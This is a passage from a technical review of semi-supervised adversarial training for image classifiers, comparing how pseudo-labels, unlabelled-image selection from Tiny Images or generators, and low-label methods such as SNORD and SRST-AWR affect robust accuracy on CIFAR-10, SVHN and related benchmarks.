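SVHN suits this test because it has a core training set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of 531,000 easier ones. Carmon and colleagues used a WRN-16-8 and a budget of 4/255, because at 8/255 their attack was still finding new failures after 1,000 steps, which would have made the measurements unreliable. Uesato and colleagues kept 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, and used the usual budget for each dataset. The table gives robust accuracies, and its last column shows the gain from pseudo-labels as a share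 of the gain from true labels.

| Experiment | Labelled images only | With pseudo-labels | With true labels | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN, 73,000 labelled and 531,000 extra | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 4,000 labelled and 32,000 extra | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN, 1,000 labelled and 60,000 extra | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |

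In the first experiment, using true labels instead of pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 0.4 points, barely more than the variation between repeated runs. When Carmon and colleagues repeated the comparison with randomised smoothing, the difference was at most one point. Uesato and colleagues say that UAT++ captures more than 95% of the improvement from true labels. That figure seems to be the ratio of the two final accuracies, since the ratios of the gains are 94% and 91%.

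In ordinary training on SVHN, pseudo-labels are much less effective than true labels. The core set alone gave a standard accuracy of 96.6%, which pseudo-labels raised to 97.1% and true labels to 98.2%. Pseudo-labels therefore brought less than a third of the gain from true labels, whereas in adversarial training they brought nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy. This fits the idea that adversarial training is limited mainly by a lack of images, while ordinary training on the same data is limited mainly by a lack of correct labels for difficult images.

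The pseudo-labeller of Carmon and colleagues mislabelled only 1.6% of the extra SVHN images, so their test gives little evidence about the effect of poor pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues measured these accuracies with the 20-step attack, which overstated the robustness of their best CIFAR-10 network by more than seven points. The absolute figures are probably too high, but the differences between the three networks in each comparison are more reliable because all three were tested with the same attack.

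### Virtual adversarial training and data augmentation

Both groups also checked whether other methods of getting more out of a small labelled set would do as well. One of these, virtual adversarial training, is an established way to use unlabelled images in ordinary classification. It penalises a network for changing its prediction when an image changes slightly. It uses the network's own prediction in place of a label and estimates the most harmful change in one step, which takes little compute.

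Carmon and colleagues adapted virtual adversarial training to robustness by using a full PGD attack. They applied the whole TRADES loss to labelled images and only its stability term to unlabelled ones. With a WRN-28-10 and the same 500,000 images, this reached 56.5% robust accuracy, six points below robust self-training and only about one point above the published TRADES network. Its standard accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 89.7% for robust self-training. Virtual adversarial training often includes a term that rewards confident predictions on unlabelled images. In tests with a smaller network, adding this term lowered robust accuracy from 53.6% to 15.4% at the highest weight.

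The only significant difference between this method and robust self-training is the classification term on the unlabelled images, so the six-point gap measures what the pseudo-labels contribute. A network trained on the stability term alone benefits little from the extra images, even though that term in theory needs no labels.

Uesato and colleagues kept the one-step attack in their version of virtual adversarial training. Their online-target variant uses nearly the same loss but a ten-step attack, and it scored 6.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points higher on SVHN. A strong attack during training evidently matters for unlabelled images as well as labelled ones.

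Data augmentation creates altered copies of the labelled images instead of adding new ones. Carmon and colleagues tried Cutout, which blanks out a random square, and AutoAugment, which applies combinations of colour and geometric changes chosen by an automated search. Their baseline without extra data reached 47.5% robust accuracy. Cutout raised this to 51.2%, while AutoAugment left it almost unchanged at 47.4%. The baseline was low because robust accuracy fell late in training and these runs did not stop early. Cutout was still well below the 55.4% of the TRADES network.

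The order is reversed for standard accuracy. Ordinary training with AutoAugment gives the same network 97.4% accuracy, one percentage point more than self-training with half a million extra images. At least under these training settings, how much a method improved standard accuracy was a poor guide to how much it improved robustness.

### How accurate the pseudo-labels need to be

Uesato and colleagues corrupted labels on purpose to see how many errors their method could tolerate. They used 20,000 CIFAR-10 images to train pseudo-labellers and another 20,000 for adversarial training with fixed targets. Of the second group, 4,000 kept their correct labels and 16,000 received faulty ones. The faults were of two kinds:

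- Random errors replaced the correct label with any other class.
- Correlated errors came from pseudo-labellers trained on between 500 and 20,000 images, which were wrong 48% to 7% of the time. These errors are more realistic because they follow a pattern, such as mistaking one kind of animal for another.

Robust accuracy hardly changed as random label errors rose from 1% to 20%, or as correlated errors rose from 7% to 23%. With half of the labels randomly wrong, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points and was still 8.0 points above that of the best method that used no unlabelled images. With 48% correlated errors, the advantage was 6.3 points. In ordinary training, by contrast, standard accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each extra point of correlated error.

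Uesato and colleagues explain this by dividing robust error into two parts. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" is bad training for telling cats from dogs, but it still trains the network to give the same answer for all slightly altered versions of the picture. Most errors made by adversarially trained networks occur because the answer changes between these versions.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) concluded the opposite in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, arguing that the bottleneck is the quality of pseudo-labels. They kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and trained a small network, ResNet-10, on many combinations of label accuracy and number of unlabelled images. For a fixed number of images, more accurate labels raised both standard and robust accuracy. Adding images helped when their labels were good, but poor labels did more harm as their number grew.

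Zhang, Han and colleagues' pseudo-labeller, trained once on the 4,000 labelled images, was right about 73% of the time. To improve on it, they trained two networks together, which is called co-training. Both networks learn from the labelled images, and a penalty on disagreement pushes them towards the same predictions for the unlabelled ones, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. Networks trained this way gradually become identical, and then neither can correct the other. To keep them different, the researchers also trained each network on adversarial examples made against the other. The labels from co-training were 80% to 90% correct, depending on the number of unlabelled images. On SVHN, accuracy rose from about 82% to between 89% and 92%.

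Adversarial training on the better labels gave higher standard and robust accuracy with both TRADES and the min-max objective. The robust accuracies come from PGD attacks with 5 and 20 steps, which are weak tests, but the gain in standard accuracy does not depend on any attack.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A pseudo-labeller with 73% accuracy mislabels 27% of images, just beyond the range of error rates in which Uesato and colleagues found almost no effect. Zhang, Han and colleagues also used up to 46,000 pseudo-labelled images with 4,000 labelled ones. This ratio of more than eleven to one, compared with four to one in the corrupted-label experiment, gave correct labels less chance to outweigh faulty ones. Label quality is therefore likely to be a bottleneck when labels are scarce and pseudo-labels are numerous. It matters less with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels,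 which produce a pseudo-labeller with 96% accuracy. Carmon and colleagues found that even 8,000 labels were enough to match the best fully supervised network, although the classifier that selected their extra images was trained on all 50,000.

### Why a wrong label can cost more under adversarial training

Suppose a pseudo-labeller has labelled a cat as a dog. Ordinary training pushes the network to answer "dog" for that one picture. Under the min-max objective, PGD first looks for the change that most reduces the probability of "dog", which often makes the picture look more like a cat to the network. The network is then trained to answer "dog" for this more cat-like picture. The objective requires the same answer for every change within the budget, so the wrong label applies to a whole region around the picture, and the decision boundary has to bend around that region. With TRADES, the attack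 doesn't use the label, but the stability term still spreads a wrong answer across the same region.

In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) make the first part of this argument for video anomaly detection, the task of finding the frames of surveillance footage that show an accident or a crime. The training labels indicate only whether a video contains an anomaly somewhere, so they train a network without attacks, use it to pseudo-label short segments of the anomalous videos, and then train adversarially with those pseudo-labels. They argue that wrong labels give the network contradictory training signals, which lead it to overfit those labels and learn an unstable decision boundary.

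They addressed this by adding synthetic anomalies with exact labels, which they made by distorting a moving region of a normal video. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous frame gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and a successful attack can push the figure below that. On the anomalous videos of the UCF-Crime dataset, training on pseudo-labels alone gave an AUROC of 60.7% without an attack and 15.4% under one. Adding the synthetic anomalies barely changed the first figure, to 60.1%, but raised the second to 53.4%. Cleaner labels may not explain all of this improvement, because the synthetic anomalies are also additional training data.

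Another of their experiments comes closer to such a test, since it changed the pseudo-labels and left the videos alone. A segment counts as anomalous if its score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5, and moving the threshold changes which segments get the wrong label. The results for the anomalous videos of the ShanghaiTech dataset were:

| Threshold | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
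| 0.3 | 65.6% | 21.7% |
| 0.5 | 62.3% | 61.9% |
| 0.7 | 59.6% | 23.4% |

The choice of labels changed the score by six points without an attack and by forty points under attack. The effect almost disappears over the full test set, most of which is normal footage. Nafez and colleagues do not report how many labels were wrong at each threshold.

In the corrupted-label experiment on CIFAR-10, by contrast, robust accuracy was the less sensitive of the two measures. This may be because the CIFAR-10 network had 4,000 correct labels spread over all ten classes. In the video datasets, every frame of a normal video has a correct label, but the pseudo-labeller labels every segment of the anomalous videos, both normal and anomalous, so no real anomaly has a label that is certain to be right. A modest number of reliable labels in every class may protect adversarial training better than a low overall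 error rate.

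## Choosing the unlabelled images

Robust self-training needs unlabelled images that resemble the labelled ones, but most pictures on the web do not resemble them. For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its makers entered 75,062 words into image search engines and shrank the results to 32 pixels square, without checking them by hand. CIFAR-10 comes from the same collection, but human labellers picked out its images and rejected line drawings and pictures with more than one object. Most of the collection's other pictures belong to none of the ten classes, and the search word that found a picture is only a weak guide to what it shows.

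### Mining Tiny Images with a trained selector

The procedure in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* ignores the search words when it picks the images and relies on a classifier trained for the purpose:

1. Combine the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one million random pictures whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10.
2. Train a WRN-28-10 on this mixture with eleven outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for "none of these".
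3. Remove every picture in the collection that is a near-copy of a CIFAR-10 test image.
4. Run the classifier on the remaining pictures and keep, for each of the ten classes, the 50,000 that it assigns to that class with the highest confidence.

In the second step, half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the random pictures. The resulting selector distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other pictures with 93.8% accuracy. This accuracy began to fall late in training, so Carmon and colleagues used an earlier version of the network. They chose that version partly by its results on the CIFAR-10 test images, so the selection used a little information about the test set.

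The third step removes copies of the test images, because a network that trains on them will look more robust than it is. Carmon and colleagues removed every picture within a Euclidean distance of 2,000 of a test image, on the 0–255 scale, which is a typical difference of about 36 per colour value. This removed about 13.5 million of the 79.3 million pictures. Most of them were probably just similar to a test image in colour and brightness, since 10,000 test images can hardly have that many real copies. The loss did little harm because 65.8 million candidates remained.

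Selecting the same number of images for each class keeps the extra set balanced, but it also means accepting weak candidates for classes that are rare in the collection. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer show neither animal. Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90% to 95% of the 500,000 images are relevant. They decided against improving the selector, partly because other applications will also have imperfect data and partly because a more advanced selector would have made the comparison with TRADES less fair.

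### Filtering by search word

For each CIFAR-10 class, Uesato and colleagues kept pictures found by searching for the class name or a more specific word for the same thing. This left about two million pictures, including one million for "dog" but only 50,000 for "deer" or "frog". They then used an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to estimate the probability that each picture belonged to the class its search word implied. They discarded pictures with a probability below 0.5 and took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class, which gave sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 images. Some classes had too few pictures for the largest set, so they repeated pictures to make up the number.

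This classifier had no "none of these" output, so it had to place every picture in one of the ten classes. Excluding irrelevant pictures therefore depended heavily on the search words.

Uesato and colleagues looked for near-copies of test images by comparing GIST descriptors, which summarise a picture's overall layout, and removed about one million pictures. In an earlier version of their work, they removed only exact copies, and robust accuracy was 0.5 to 2 points higher in every experiment. That error is large, given that UAT++ led the TRADES network of the same depth by only 0.8 points under the strongest attack.

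### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In 2020 the makers of Tiny Images withdrew the collection and asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Other researchers had found racist and misogynistic labels and offensive pictures in it. Both groups had published their selected images, and later researchers have continued to train on the set of 500,000. They can repeat the adversarial training, but without the full collection nobody can repeat the selection, test a better selector on the same images, apply a stricter rule for near-copies, or draw a fresh sample of irrelevant pictures for comparison. Generated images avoid the dependence on a web collection.

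### How much irrelevant images hurt

Carmon and colleagues extended the Gaussian model to a collection in which only a share α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant. The rest contain only noise, without the class mean μ. Self-training assigns pseudo-labels to all the inputs, relevant or not, so the signal in the final classifier shrinks from γμ, its value when every input was relevant, to αγμ. Here γ is the surplus of correct over wrong pseudo-labels among the relevant inputs.

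The signal is weaker by a factor of α, while the noise is the same as before for a given total number of inputs. The noise therefore has to shrink by the same factor. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of inputs, so the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α²:

$$\tilde{n} \;\ge\; n_0 \cdot \frac{288\,\varepsilon^2}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}}$$

Only a share α of this total is relevant, so the number of relevant inputs required grows by a factor of 1/α. In the earlier example with d = 10⁹, the guarantee required 4.6 million unlabelled inputs when all were relevant. If half are irrelevant, it requires 18.4 million, of which 9.2 million are relevant. A developer who could identify the irrelevant inputs would do better to discard them.

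Carmon and colleagues also proved that self-training cannot avoid this growth. For at least one choice of μ, the robust error is about one half when the total is below some smaller constant times the same expression. The proof does not cover methods that detect and ignore irrelevant inputs.

To test this on photographs, they mixed their selected images with random pictures from Tiny Images, which rarely show any of the ten classes. Each mixture contained 500,000 images, and the proportion of selected ones varied from none to all. They ran robust self-training on each mixture with a small network, WRN-40-2, which reached 52.1% robust accuracy without extra data. The gain rose almost steadily with the proportion of selected images. It was still noticeable at 50%, and at 80% it was close to the gain from using only selected images.

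Entirely random images gave a negligible gain in adversarial training but did no harm. A moderately good selector is therefore enough for this method, and a poor one mostly wastes computation. Randomised smoothing was more sensitive to the choice of images. When selected images made up none or only 20% of the extra data, the smoothed classifier did worse than one trained without extra data.

Uesato and colleagues measured more directly how much robust accuracy is lost by using imperfect images. They trained with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabelled images, which were either from the rest of CIFAR-10 or web images they had selected from Tiny Images. Robust accuracy under the 20-step attack was 54.1% with the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images and 48.6% with the web images, compared with 32.5% for the labelled images alone. The web images gave about three quarters of the gain from the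 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images.

Part of the damage may come from batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using averages over the current batch. Unusual images distort those averages for the labelled images too. Uesato and colleagues found that passing labelled and unlabelled images through the network separately helped slightly. They suspected that unusual images did more harm than wrong pseudo-labels did.

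### How many images to collect

The two groups got opposite results from their largest sets. The table gives the accuracies of a 34-layer network trained with UAT++ and of the published TRADES network of the same depth.

| Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
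| 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |

Increasing the set from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered all three figures, and the network then scored below TRADES under MultiTargeted. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of unsuitable images in the biggest set. The repeated images and the network's limited size may also have contributed.

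Carmon and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results with 500,000 images. They searched the whole collection instead of only the two million images with matching search words, so they could take 50,000 per class without going as far down the list. The groups also used different training settings, so the selection may not explain the whole difference.

Carmon and colleagues also trained on random subsets of their 500,000 images. With 100,000 images they got about half of the full gain, and the curve flattened as the set grew, even on a logarithmic scale. With 40,000 extra images the network did worse than TRADES without any, which they attributed to training settings that did not suit so small a set. They had not tuned the settings for each size and warned against reading a trend into the results. The most they would conclude was that the benefit levelled off at around 500,000 images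 for their network and computing budget.

They could not test larger sets properly because Tiny Images contains few other relevant images, so each addition would have been less relevant than the last. They expected the limit to rise with more computation and better training. This proved correct when later networks were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

### Images from other domains

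Some researchers deliberately use images from other domains. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analyse self-training on unlabelled inputs from a shifted distribution. They prove that such inputs can reduce the number of labels needed for robustness, and in some settings can help more than inputs from the original distribution. The shifted inputs must still share some structure with the task.

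Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) drop that requirement in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*. They train the network to give every class the same probability on images that belong to none of the classes. They argue that these unrelated images share certain features with the training images, such as textures, that are useless or harmful for the task. Training the network this way teaches it to rely less on those features.

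This may explain why random pictures helped so little in Carmon and colleagues' mixing experiment. Robust self-training labels every picture as one of the ten classes, even if the picture shows none of them, so the network isn't trained to discard the shared features.

### Keeping only the images near the decision boundary

Extra images also make training longer. A more recent group of methods starts from a set of suitable images and keeps only a small part of it. Their developers argue that images near the decision boundary are the most useful, because a small perturbation can change their predicted class. Finding them by running PGD on every image would use up much of the time saved, so the methods take the boundary of the ordinary pseudo-labeller as a guide. There are three ways to select the images:

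- **Low confidence.** Sort the images by the probability that the pseudo-labeller gives to its predicted class, and take the lowest.
- **k-means clustering.** Take the values in the network's last layer before the output as a description of each image, and group these descriptions into clusters. For each image, compute the distances d₁ and d₂ to the nearest and second-nearest cluster centres, and select the images with the smallest difference d₂ − d₁.
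- **Gaussian mixture.** Fit a set of overlapping Gaussian distributions to the same descriptions, and select the images whose two most likely Gaussians have nearly equal probabilities.

Selecting images by the network's confidence is the simplest method, but neural networks are often confident when they are wrong. The least confident predictions also include many odd images that are not near any useful decision boundary. Clustering uses the arrangement of all the images instead of one output score.

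Training only on boundary images led to overfitting, so a fixed proportion of the selected set is drawn at random from the remaining images. The best proportion of boundary images was 40% when selecting a fifth of a generated CIFAR-10 set and 60% when selecting a tenth of the extra SVHN images. The developers recommend a lower proportion when the selected set is larger.

They tested the methods on the 500,000 images mined from Tiny Images, using TRADES and a WRN-28-10. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.2% without extra images and 58.6% with all of them. The results for smaller sets were:

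| Share of the images kept | Random | Low confidence | Gaussian mixture | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.8% | 51.5% | 52.1% | 52.9% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 55.3% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 57.8% |

A fifth of the images, selected with k-means, gave 91% of the gain from the full set, compared with 53% for a random fifth. On SVHN, robust accuracy was 75.2% with a tenth of the extra images and 75.3% with all 531,000. The developers claim nearly identical robust accuracy with 5 to 10 times less extra data. The factor of 10 holds for SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 keeping only a tenth lowers robust accuracy by more than three points.

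A smaller-scale test on chest X-rays gave similar results. It used 852 labelled images, most of them for training, and a set of unlabelled images from another source. Robust accuracy was 58% with all the unlabelled images, 56% with a tenth of them chosen by k-means, and 53% with a random tenth.

These methods select images near the boundary, whereas Carmon and colleagues kept the images with the highest confidence. The two approaches are compatible because the CIFAR-10 tests started from images that the earlier selector had already accepted, and even the least certain of these were likely to show one of the ten classes. In an unfiltered collection, most low-confidence images would be irrelevant, so selection near the boundary is a second step, after a filter for relevance.

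### Generating boundary images directly

If the extra images come from a generative model, selecting a fifth of them wastes the time spent on the other four fifths. The developers therefore also adjusted the generator, a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise from a random starting point step by step. They continued its training for a few passes with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_2(\hat{x}) - d_1(\hat{x})\big]$$

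The first term is the generator's usual training loss. In the second, x̂ is the image the generator produces by removing one step of noise from a noised training image. The distances d₁ and d₂ are defined as in the k-means method, with cluster centres computed from the labelled images. The penalty pushes the generator towards images that lie between two clusters. Training worked best with λ between 0.4 and 0.6 and with 10 to 20 passes. Longer training made the images hard to recognise. The final set again mixes boundary images with ordinary ones from the original generator.

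With 200,000 images produced this way, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.4%. Selecting the same number from a million generated images gave 57.2%, and using the whole million gave 58.4%.

### How much time selection saves

The developers report that their methods cut the total running time by a factor of 3 to 4. The table shows how many hours it took to reach the best result on one A100 graphics processor when k-means keeps 20% of the images. These hours don't include the time to generate the images.

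| Dataset and extra images | All images | Selected fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, collected | 28.5 | 14.8 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 57.1 | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| SVHN, collected | 8.4 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| SVHN, generated | 17.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The claim therefore holds for generated images, but the saving on collected images is about half. The total time for CIFAR-10, including generation, falls from 61.0 hours to 19.1 with selection and to 15.7 with the adjusted generator.

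The saving also depends on how long the full run lasts. The developers count every epoch as 50,000 images, so a smaller set does not shorten an epoch. The time falls because training on the selected CIFAR-10 images peaks at about 100 epochs, compared with 200 for all the collected images and 400 for all the generated ones. When the developers stopped the full runs at 100 epochs too, robust accuracy was 57.6% with all the collected images, compared with 57.8% with the selected ones. For generated images, the figures were 55.9% and 57.2%. On collected images, stopping early provides nearly all of the time saving by itself, and selection adds only 0.2 points of accuracy.

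The full runs in these comparisons, which lowered the learning rate in sudden steps, were also not the best available. With a gradual decrease and the full number of epochs, training on all the images reached 59.8% with collected images and 59.9% with generated ones, two to three points above training on the selected fifth.

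## Training with few labels or none

Carmon and colleagues trained their pseudo-labeller and their image selector on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. With only a few labels per class, the pseudo-labeller makes many mistakes, and adversarial training then fits the network to them. Most remedies improve the pseudo-labels or limit the damage from wrong ones. Others train the network to extract useful features before using any labels.

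### What goes wrong

In *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2024) trained a small network, ResNet-18, with UAT++ on CIFAR-10. The network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.1% with 10% of the labels, 27.2% with 1%, and 11.3% with 0.1% (four or five labelled images per class).

Self-training fails sooner on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. With less than 10% of its labels, existing methods often started with more than 45% of their pseudo-labels wrong. As the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 30% to about 50%, standard accuracy fell by around 30% and robust accuracy by around 20%. These are probably relative falls, because none of the low-label methods that Wu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 exceeded 24% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and losing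 20 percentage points would have left almost none. Either way, the tolerance for wrong labels that Uesato and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 does not extend to error rates this high.

### Better pseudo-labellers

An ordinary pseudo-labeller learns only from the labelled images. Semi-supervised methods, developed for classification without attacks, also learn from the unlabelled ones. FixMatch, the usual choice here, makes a lightly altered and a heavily altered copy of each unlabelled image. If the network gives one class a probability above a threshold on the lightly altered copy, FixMatch trains the network to predict that class on the heavily altered one.

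*Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (Ye, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) reports that a FixMatch network trained with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels reached 95.1% accuracy on clean test images, close to the 96.0% that Carmon and colleagues' pseudo-labeller reached with all 50,000 labels. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with 4,000 labels was only 59.7%, so about 40% of the pseudo-labels would be wrong.

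Wu and colleagues' method, SNORD, combines a semi-supervised pseudo-labeller with two ways of handling its errors. The first changes the target for each image x:

$$\hat{y} = \lambda\, p(x) + (1-\lambda)\, y^{*}$$

Here p(x) is the pseudo-labeller's set of class probabilities, and y\* is the true label for a labelled image or a class drawn at random according to p(x) for an unlabelled one. If the pseudo-labeller gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, a conventional pseudo-label is always "cat", whereas SNORD draws "dog" 40% of the time. Averaged over many draws, the target equals p(x), so the network does not learn to treat a doubtful label as certain. Values of λ between 0.25 and 0.5 worked about equally well.

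The second change is to keep training the pseudo-labeller alongside the robust network, so the targets improve and vary between epochs. The robust network then minimises the TRADES loss with the pseudo-label ŷ in the classification term.

Nearly all of SNORD's gain comes from its semi-supervised pseudo-labeller. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, replacing an ordinary pseudo-labeller with this one raised robust accuracy from 31.7% to 48.7%, and SNORD's two other changes together raised it to 49.5%. With 5% of the CIFAR-100 labels, robust accuracy rose from 14.5% to 22.8% with the new pseudo-labeller and to 23.4% with all three changes.

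### Weighting the stability term

The stability term can also do harm when the network's answer for the clean image is wrong, because it then trains the network to keep that answer under attack. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, derive two upper bounds on robust error that take this into account, both tighter than the bound of Zhai and colleagues. One weights each case in which an attack changes the answer by the probability that the clean answer was right, and the other by the probability that the attacked answer is wrong.

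Nobody knows these probabilities for an unlabelled image, so Yang and colleagues estimate them with a FixMatch network, which they call the teacher. Their training loss, SRST-AWR, has three terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} L(\theta,x,y) + \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{\tilde x\in\tilde S}\Big[\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(\tilde x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde x)\big) + \beta\, w(\tilde x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

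The first term is the classification loss on the labelled images, with slightly softened labels. The second is a distillation term, which trains the network to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities, f_T, instead of only its top class. The third is the stability term of TRADES, multiplied by a weight for each image:

$$w(x) = \tfrac12\Big[f_T(x)\cdot f_\theta(x) + 1 - f_T(x)\cdot f_\theta(x+\delta)\Big]$$

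Each dot product measures agreement with the teacher. Suppose there are two classes, and an attack lowers the network's probability for "cat" from 80% to 20%. If the teacher gives "cat" 90%, the weight is 0.74. If the teacher gives it 10%, the weight is only 0.26, because the network's clean answer is probably wrong and the attack has moved the network towards the right one.

Yang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-5 on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Robust self-training with an ordinary pseudo-labeller reached 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and switching to the FixMatch teacher raised this to 49.3%. The full method reached 51.7%, and replacing its distillation term with hard labels lowered this to 50.0%. With 500 labels, the full method reached 50.8%, but giving every image a weight of 1 reduced this to 43.9%.

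TRADES also reached 51.7% with all 50,000 labels. This comparison is between a newer loss and an older one, so it doesn't show that the remaining labels are worthless. When Yang and colleagues used their weighted loss with all the labels, standard accuracy rose from 83.9% to 87.0% and robust accuracy rose by 0.3 points. They name both the test set and a validation set as the basis for choosing the final network, so their accuracies may be slightly too high.

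### Choosing how strong each perturbation should be

Ye and colleagues leave the pseudo-labels alone and change the attack. A perturbation of 8/255 may push one image far across a decision boundary and barely move another one over it. Their method, SSAT-MBI, therefore looks for a perturbed image that crosses the boundary by a limited margin:

$$d(x') = \max_k s_k(x') - \sum_j \tilde{y}_j\, s_j(x')$$

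Here s is the set of temperature-adjusted class probabilities the network gives for the perturbed image x′, and ỹ is the label, written as probabilities if it comes from the teacher. For a labelled image, the margin is zero while the correct class has the highest probability and grows once another class has a higher probability.

Training proceeds in three steps for each image:

1. Run PGD as usual to get a fully perturbed image.
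2. Search along the straight line between the clean image and this one for the furthest point whose margin stays below a threshold ρ. Each step of the search halves the remaining interval and takes only one forward pass through the network.
3. Minimise a TRADES loss whose stability term is a weighted average over the intermediate image and the fully perturbed one.

The fully perturbed image stays in the loss because the milder one prepares the network less well for strong attacks. Ye and colleagues also vary the perturbation budget during training, raising it from zero to 10/255 over the first 70 epochs and then lowering it to 8/255.

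The two changes together raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.7% to 51.2%, averaged over three runs. The gain is larger than the variation between runs, but much smaller than the gain from a better pseudo-labeller.

### Comparing the results

All the robust accuracies in the table are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

| Tested by | Method | Labels | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
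|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Robust self-training, ordinary pseudo-labeller | 4,000 | WRN-28-5 | 79.8% | 46.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Robust self-training, FixMatch | 4,000 | WRN-28-5 | 83.4% | 49.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | SRST-AWR | 4,000 | WRN-28-5 | 84.6% | 51.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | TRADES | 50,000 | WRN-28-5 | 83.9% | 51.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | Robust self-training, FixMatch | 4,000 | WRN-28-5 | 82.7% | 50.7% |
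| Ye and colleagues | SSAT-MBI | 4,000 | WRN-28-5 | 83.3% | 51.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | SRST-AWR | 4,000 | WRN-28-5 | 84.2% | 51.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | SSAT-MBI with the SRST-AWR weight | 4,000 | WRN-28-5 | 84.6% | 52.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | SNORD | 90 | ResNet-18 | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | SNORD | 4,500 | ResNet-18 | 82.7% | 49.1% |

The WRN-28-5 results with 4,000 labels can be compared with one another, since both groups got almost the same robust accuracy from SRST-AWR. The SNORD results can be compared only with other ResNet-18 results from the same experiments. None of these results can be compared with the 59.5% that Carmon and colleagues got with a larger network and 500,000 additional images.

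On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues reported 25.6% for SRST-AWR and 14.7% for robust self-training with an ordinary pseudo-labeller. When Ye and colleagues gave both methods FixMatch pseudo-labels, robust self-training scored slightly higher, at 26.2% to 25.1%. SRST-AWR's large lead on CIFAR-100 therefore came mostly from better pseudo-labels. The SVHN results are less stable. With 1,000 labels, SRST-AWR scored 50.8% in one group's experiments and 45.0% in the other's, where the standard deviation between runs was over four points.

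Earlier low-label results measured only with PGD can be misleading. ARMOURED, a method that trains several networks together to select reliable pseudo-labels, scored 55.1% under seven-step PGD but only 35.2% under AutoAttack. SRST-AWR, on the same type of network, scored 52.4% under PGD and 47.4% under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues attribute ARMOURED's lower score under AutoAttack to gradient masking, in which the gradients fail to lead PGD to adversarial examples that exist.

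Wu and colleagues report in their conference abstract that SNORD improves robust accuracy "by up to 22%" over earlier methods. This matches the relative gain on CIFAR-100 with 2% of the labels, where robust accuracy rose four points, from 18.5% with the best earlier method to 22.5% with SNORD.

SNORD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changes between 90 and 4,500 labels, so the number of labels no longer limits it. But the unlabelled images also come from CIFAR-10, with their labels hidden. People had already checked that each one showed one of the ten classes, and the classes are equally common. A developer with 90 labels and unfiltered images from the web would have neither advantage. Wu and colleagues also set aside a tenth of the training images for validation. If the labels of those 5,000 images guided any choices during training, the method used far more than 90 labels.

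### Avoiding pseudo-labels altogether

A network for two-class problems can learn from unlabelled images without guessing their labels. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training without Guessing Labels*, Wu, Vazelhes and Gu (2023) treat every unlabelled example as both positive and negative. They train for a high AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one.

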